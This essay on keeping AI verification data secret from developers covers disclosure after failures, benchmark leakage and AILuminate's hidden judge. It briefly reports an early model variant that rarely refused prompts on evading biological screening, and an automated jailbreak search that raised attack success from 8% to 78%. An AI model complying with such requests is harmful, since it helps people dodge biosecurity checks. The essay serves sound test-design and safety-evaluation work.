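Binding rules are still in preparation. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in notice 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal as a general framework, with a second proposal planned for 2026 to apply it to particular areas of aviation.

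Under a 2023 proposal for aviation, a certification team would hold back part of the data from every collection campaign a company ran. The withheld set would then grow with the development data, and the team would have unseen samples for each new version of the model. But both sets would come from the same campaigns, and perhaps from the same cameras and airports, so the team would still need some data from elsewhere. It should also hold back whole flights rather than random video frames.

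### Who should hold the data

A company can leave the data with a separate internal team, give it to an outside evaluator or let a regulator keep it. Keeping the data further from the developers protects it better against pressure from the company but costs more.

| Who holds the data | What this prevents | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A separate team in the company | Casual access by developers; tests that nobody records | Cheapest, but the team has the same managers and deadlines as the developers |
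| An outside evaluator | Managers relaxing the rules to meet a release date | Fees and confidential access to the model; the evaluator may want the company's business again |
| A regulator | Release of a failed model, where the law gives it that power; different standards for different companies | Public money, scarce expertise and delay; one leak spoils the test for every company |

Keeping verification data with a separate team works well against accidents and curiosity, which are probably the most common causes of direct access. It works less well when a manager who oversees both teams wants to know why the model failed. The separate team may also share the developers' assumptions, such as what fog looks like.

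Language models often run only on the developer's own servers. An outside evaluator who tests such a model with 300 secret questions therefore also sends those questions to the developer. The developer can promise not to keep them, or let the evaluator run the model on separate machines. Many developers will be reluctant to do the second, because the model is their most valuable product.

Regulators can require a test and act on its result, but a test set shared by many companies becomes less reliable sooner. If 20 companies each test five versions of a detector on the same 300 images, the regulator has given out 100 scores. Each company learns only from its own five scores unless the companies share results, but every additional attempt gives a bad detector another chance to pass by luck.

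The FDA's approach to medical images combines two of these arrangements. The company keeps the data behind its own firewall, and the regulator reviews how the company tested the device. This costs far less than a national collection of secret scans, but it relies on honest records. For a high-risk system, an outside evaluator could hold a second, smaller set and use it only before release. If the model did much better on the company's set than on the evaluator's, both sides would have reason to look for a leak.

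### The objection that secret tests escape scrutiny

A serious drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't judge a test they can't see. A company could release a dangerous model or reject a safe one because of mistakes in the test that no outsider was able to point out.

Such mistakes are common in public tests. When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of leakage. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited these tasks too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of them are broken and withdrew its recommendation.

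The audit began with an automatic filter that flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each of these several times, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. In a separate review, five software engineers checked each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth, so the true share could be higher.

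Some of the faults make a test too hard, such as a requirement that the description leaves out. Others make it too easy, because the tests barely check the requested feature and an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The best model scored 80.3%, which is 587 tasks passed. The engineers found faults in all but 482 tasks, so the model passed at least 105 that they considered broken.

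Three experts had checked every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release, and companies across the industry then used it for a year and a half before OpenAI published its audit. Far fewer people see a secret test, so such faults could easily last longer there. They can also change the result of a verification. With a limit of 5% and 300 foggy images, a detector can miss at most eight signs and still pass, so a perfect detector would fail if nine of the images were labelled with a sign that isn't there.

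The best reply to the objection is independent audit. Test data has to be secret only from the people who build the model, so outside reviewers can examine every sample under a confidentiality agreement and publish the number and kinds of faults they found without publishing the samples. They could usefully follow the procedure of OpenAI's second audit, in which engineers formed their own opinion of a task before they looked at the automatic analysis, and passed disagreements on for further investigation.

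Auditors should also check samples that the model got right. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that a model often failed, which helps find tests that are too strict but is poor at finding ones that are too lenient. If auditors remove faulty samples only from the model's failures, its score can only go up.

Audits take skilled people a long time, and every additional reviewer could leak the data. A handful of reviewers will also miss problems that thousands of users would have found. An organisation can get some of that wider scrutiny by publishing samples after retiring them. Outsiders can then judge the quality of the tests behind past decisions, and developers can train on the retired samples.

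## What developers can be told after a failed verification

Developers can't fix a dangerous fault that nobody has told them about. But if the verification team gives them the images their detector got wrong, they will train on those images, and the team can then no longer use them to check whether the fault is gone.

In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues withhold the verification data from developers but still expect work to return to them. When verification shows that a model breaks its safety requirements under some conditions, the organisation may have to return to training, data collection or even the requirements. In the more detailed account by Paterson and colleagues, someone analyses the conditions under which the model failed, decides whether the robustness requirements need to change, and then gathers more data. In both accounts, developers learn the condition under which the model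 failed, such as fog, but do not receive a set of images.

### How much to disclose

Suppose a stop-sign detector has failed in dense fog. The verification team can choose between several kinds of answer.

| What developers receive | What they can do with it | What the verification team loses |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Hold the model back and look for weaknesses in their own data | Very little |
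| A score for each class | Work on the weakest class and see how far short it falls | Some reliability with every score, especially if the scores are precise |
| A description of the failed class | Collect their own examples, reproduce the fault and retrain | The chance to see whether developers would have dealt with this class unprompted |
| A few failure samples | Check that they have understood the description, and dispute wrong labels | Those samples and any near-copies |
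| All the failure samples | Study every error and train on it at once | All the evidence those samples could have given about the repair |

Telling developers only that their model failed protects the verification data best, but leaves them to guess why. Paterson and colleagues list six conditions for their detector, with 21 levels in total, including "no rain" and "severe damage", and any of these could be the problem. Developers under pressure may just change a few settings and resubmit, and repeated attempts also make the test less reliable.

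The precision of reported scores matters. A developer who learns that the miss rate in fog is "over 15%" knows to work on fog. A figure of 20.3% is hardly more useful for that purpose, but it lets the developer compare two similar models on the withheld images.

If developers can find or make examples of the failure class themselves, it is usually best to give them a description of it. Naming one of the 21 levels reveals nothing about the roads, cameras or signs in the verification images. The description should be measurable, such as visibility between 100 and 200 metres, and as broad as the fault.

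Until the verification team names fog as a failure class, a model's result in fog is evidence both of how well it handles fog and of how well its developers prepare for bad weather in general. Once it has, a pass shows only that the developers fixed the failures in fog. The team therefore needs some classes that it has never mentioned to them.

Economists have studied a related way to keep people from preparing too narrowly. Truong, Wang and colleagues describe a model of it in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* An assessor announces two possible weightings of the performance measures and then picks one at random, so the people being assessed have to spread their effort over all the measures. This can work better than full openness if they dislike risk and know their own strengths better than the assessor does. A verification team could similarly publish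 a long list of conditions and test a random selection for each release.

Samples are worth disclosing when a description isn't clear enough, for example when the developers can't tell what the verification team means by dense fog. The team can sometimes avoid using up verification samples by taking a few new photographs purely as illustrations.

The engineers who build the rest of the car need to know more than the model's developers do. Hawkins and colleagues require an organisation to use the verification findings to predict a model's wrong outputs, so that the wider system can respond safely. The engineers therefore need to know how often the detector misses signs in fog and for how many frames in a row. If they work separately from the developers, the verification team can give them the full figures without weakening the test.

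### One repair of the stop-sign detector

In this invented example, the verification team has 300 images for each of four classes. Three classes contain stop signs, and the detector must miss no more than 5% of them, which allows eight misses in 300. The fourth contains foggy scenes without a stop sign. Paterson and colleagues require a false-detection rate below 1% per frame, because another driver may run into a car that brakes for an imaginary sign. The team can support a rate below 1% only if the detector makes no false detections in the 300 foggy images.

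| Class | Errors allowed | First version | After one repair | After two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, clear weather | 8 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Stop sign, partly hidden | 8 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Stop sign, dense fog | 8 | **60** | 5 | 7 |
| No stop sign, dense fog | 0 | 0 | **6** | 0 |

After the first test, the team reports that the detector fails on signs in dense fog, and defines dense fog by visibility. It keeps the images and the number of misses to itself.

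The stop-sign developers are now in a similar position to the developers in the AMLAS bright-sunlight example, who found the pattern in their own internal test and could look at every error. But the stop-sign developers have been told only that the failures occur in fog and haven't seen the images, so they need an internal test with foggy images before they can examine errors of this kind.

The developers photograph 500 signs in fog and run the failed detector on them. It misses only 15, or 3%, so they have not reproduced the fault, and training on these images would probably not fix it. They ask the verification team for help and receive three of the 60 failure samples. The fog in these is much thicker than in their own photographs, for which they had judged visibility by eye.

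The team retires the three disclosed images. Each came from a different drive that supplied ten images of the class, so the team also retires the other 27 images from those drives. The 30 retired images include ten of the 60 failures.

The developers collect 2,000 more images in thicker fog and set aside 500 of them, from separate roads, as internal test data. The failed detector misses 95 of the 500, or 19%, so they have reproduced the fault and can study these errors freely. They train on the other 1,500 images, choose a version that misses eight of the 500, and declare it ready.

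For the second test, the verification team uses fresh images of dense fog from new roads. The detector misses five signs in 300, so it passes. It also gets 47 right out of the 50 old failures that the developers never saw. This puts the class failure rate at about 6%, so training has repaired roughly 94% of the failure class. The team could not have measured this repair if it had given the developers all 60 failures at the start.

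But the detector now reports a stop sign in six foggy scenes that have none. Nearly all the developers' foggy training images contained a stop sign, so the model had learned to treat fog as evidence of one. This version would have passed a retest limited to missed signs in fog.

The team reports false detections in dense fog, and the developers add foggy scenes without signs and retrain. The third version passes in all four classes. By then the team has used 1,800 foggy images, because it collected fresh ones for both fog classes in every test. It could reuse the same images for the other two classes, since the developers had learned only that the detector passed them. It should still set a limit on the number of attempts in advance.

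### Practice sets and official sets

A test's makers can also decide before any failure what developers may see, by giving them one set of examples and keeping a similar set hidden. MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks with companies and universities, does this with AILuminate, its safety test for chatbots.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a practice set and an official set of 12,000 prompts each, with 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers produced more than twice as many prompts as required, and MLCommons split them into the two sets. Developers can study and work on their model's failures on the practice set. MLCommons uses the same split for each language, and results are available so far in English and French.

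According to MLCommons' developer guide, *Technical Users*, developers can run the practice prompts on their own computers as often as they like, using a publicly available model to judge the answers. They can also take an online practice test that uses the same private judge as the official test, but they may not publish the results under the MLCommons name. Only the official test, which uses secret prompts, leads to a published grade.

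MLCommons also keeps secret the details of the judge, a set of several language models that together decide whether an answer breaks the rules. If developers had a copy, they could use it to filter their chatbot's answers and get a perfect score even if the system was not perfectly safe.

The published feedback is coarse. A chatbot gets one of five grades, both overall and for each class of hazard. "Good", for example, means the chatbot produced between half and one and a half times as many violations as a reference system.

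Knowing the hazards makes one kind of bad repair easy, which is to refuse every question on the topic. Ghosh and colleagues report a rule against this: developers may not analyse the topics in the hazard categories and tune a system to refuse questions about them selectively. Breaking the rules can lead to a permanent ban. The licence also forbids training on the sample prompts, according to the paper's list of safeguards. (The paper puts the public tenth of the practice set under a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse for any purpose with attribution, so it is unclear how far the ban reaches.)

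#### The gap between the two sets

If developers fitted their chatbots to the practice prompts, the chatbots should score lower on the official ones. MLCommons calls the online practice test "a very close approximation" of the official test but gives no figures, and nobody seems to have published a measured difference between chatbots' scores on the two tests.

A difference in failure rate between two sets of prompts would be easy to measure. If a chatbot gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, the difference between two sets of 12,000 has a standard error of only 0.13 percentage points, so a gap of more than about 0.25 points would need an explanation. For a single hazard, with 1,000 prompts in each set, the gap would have to exceed about 0.9 points.

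A small gap between practice and official results would be only limited reassurance, because both sets come from the same three main suppliers, who could write some prompts as variants of an earlier one. It would be safer to keep all variants of a prompt in one set, just as brain scans from the same patient should be kept together, and to add official prompts from a supplier who contributed nothing to the practice set.

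The two descriptions also disagree about which prompts are public. Ghosh and colleagues say the public sample is a tenth of the practice set, but according to the guide for developers, the demonstration version uses a tenth of the official test. If the guide were right, anyone could read 1,200 of the official prompts.

#### Rotation and limits on attempts

MLCommons has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. It plans to compare each chatbot's results on new and old prompts, much as the FDA recommends for reused medical cases. Truong and colleagues cite an extreme case from 2023, in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. Such comparisons are fair only if the new items are no harder. Getting the reserve prompts from the same suppliers makes this more likely, but the reserve also becomes dated as the ways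 people misuse chatbots change.

How quickly a team should replace test items depends on how many tests each item may be used in. A team that replaces 100 of its 300 foggy images before every test, oldest first, never uses an image more than three times. For chatbots, the limit should probably be low because companies can log the prompts that testers send them, as Truong and colleagues point out.

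Limiting attempts takes fewer resources than replacing data. Developers cannot run AILuminate's official test on demand, though according to its list of safeguards, MLCommons had not adopted a rule limiting each developer to a few evaluations. The practice set makes a strict limit easier to accept because developers can try out their ideas on it instead.

According to Truong and colleagues, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology often keeps its face recognition test data secret even after an evaluation is over. This protects the data for later tests but gives developers and outside researchers no examples to learn from.

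### The case for training on every known failure

All these arrangements withhold examples of real faults from the people best placed to fix them, which is hardest to justify when failures are scarce. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a small child crossing in front of a fast-moving car, where gathering data is impractical. Suppose a company has just 12 recordings of such events, and its pedestrian detector missed the child in all of them. If the verification team withholds six and the repaired detector finds the child in each, the team can claim with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below 39%. No regulator would approve a car on that basis, so the six recordings might do more good as training data.

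Training on known failures can also prevent harm when the model only memorises them, because known failures often recur. Thousands of cars may pass the same badly lit junction every day. Once someone posts a working jailbreak online, other people will copy it word for word. A model that has memorised the right response to that exact prompt is safer in practice, even if other jailbreaks still work.

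Outside researchers need examples too, because they can't tell from a grade alone why a model fails. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that public tests have given the field shared goals and driven rapid progress.

These are good reasons to disclose some failures, but they rarely require disclosing all of them at once. Six withheld recordings are too few to show that a repair worked well, but they can help prevent the release of one that did nothing. If the repaired detector still misses 70% of such children, its chance of getting all six right is less than one in a thousand.

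Developers can also train on all 12 recordings and still learn something about generalisation by using leave-one-out, which Hawkins and colleagues mention as a remedy for overfitting during development. Developers would repeat the repair 12 times, each time leaving out a different recording and testing on it. If 11 of the 12 repaired models handle the recording they didn't train on, the repair method probably works beyond its examples, and the developers can then train the final model on all 12. However, this requires 12 extra training runs and doesn't test the final model on any case it hasn't seen.

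For outside researchers, Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's questions and answers private and publishing its design, meaning what the test is intended to measure and the evidence that it does so. The College Board already does this with the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Readers can then challenge the choice of hazards, but to diagnose a particular failure they still need retired samples, a practice set or confidential access.

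#### When to disclose, and which claim to give up

Full disclosure makes sense when a failure is so rare that the withheld samples could never support a useful claim. The organisation can then make no claim about the failure rate of the whole class. It can still report that the model handles the 12 known cases, along with the leave-one-out result. The rest of the safety case has to depend on other measures, such as a second sensor or a lower speed near schools.

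Urgency can also justify giving developers the failure samples, though often less than it seems, because retraining is not the only quick response. Hawkins and colleagues describe a self-driving car that monitors the light level and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark for its pedestrian detector. A car maker could do the same for fog while it collects new images. If that isn't possible and people are in danger, the developers should get the failure samples immediately. Until fresh samples are available for verification, the company can claim only that it has fixed the reported cases.

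A recent test of a language model shows how fast such repairs can be. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, assessed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, without the separate filters that normally screen requests, that rarely refused the prompts in a benchmark on evading biological screening. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November, including one that refused every request on the task. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

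Versions with the full production safeguards had refused the task throughout, so the fault affected one of several layers of protection. A score of 100% on the retest is good evidence that the reported fault is gone. How well it shows that the model refuses similar requests in other forms depends on how much the retest differed from the first test and on what OpenAI knew about the benchmark. For a task this narrow, refusing every request may be the right repair. For a broader task, the testers would also need harmless questions about biology, just as the stop-sign team needed foggy scenes without signs.

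Disclosing failures does the least harm when the verification team can easily replace the samples it reveals. If a simulator can produce 300 new scenes overnight, the team can hand over every failure and test on new scenes the next day. It loses only the old samples as evidence, but the new result covers only the kinds of scene the simulator can produce. New jailbreaks can also be easy to produce. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues report, the company PRISM Eval used an automated search to raise the effectiveness of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one chatbot were often less effective on others, so testers should run the search again on the repaired model instead of relying on prompts that worked on the old one.

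Whatever the reason for disclosure, the team should record it in the verification log that AMLAS already requires. The entry should give the date, the samples released, the near-copies retired and the claims that depended on them. Otherwise, someone preparing the next safety case may mistake a perfect score on the released samples for evidence of robustness.
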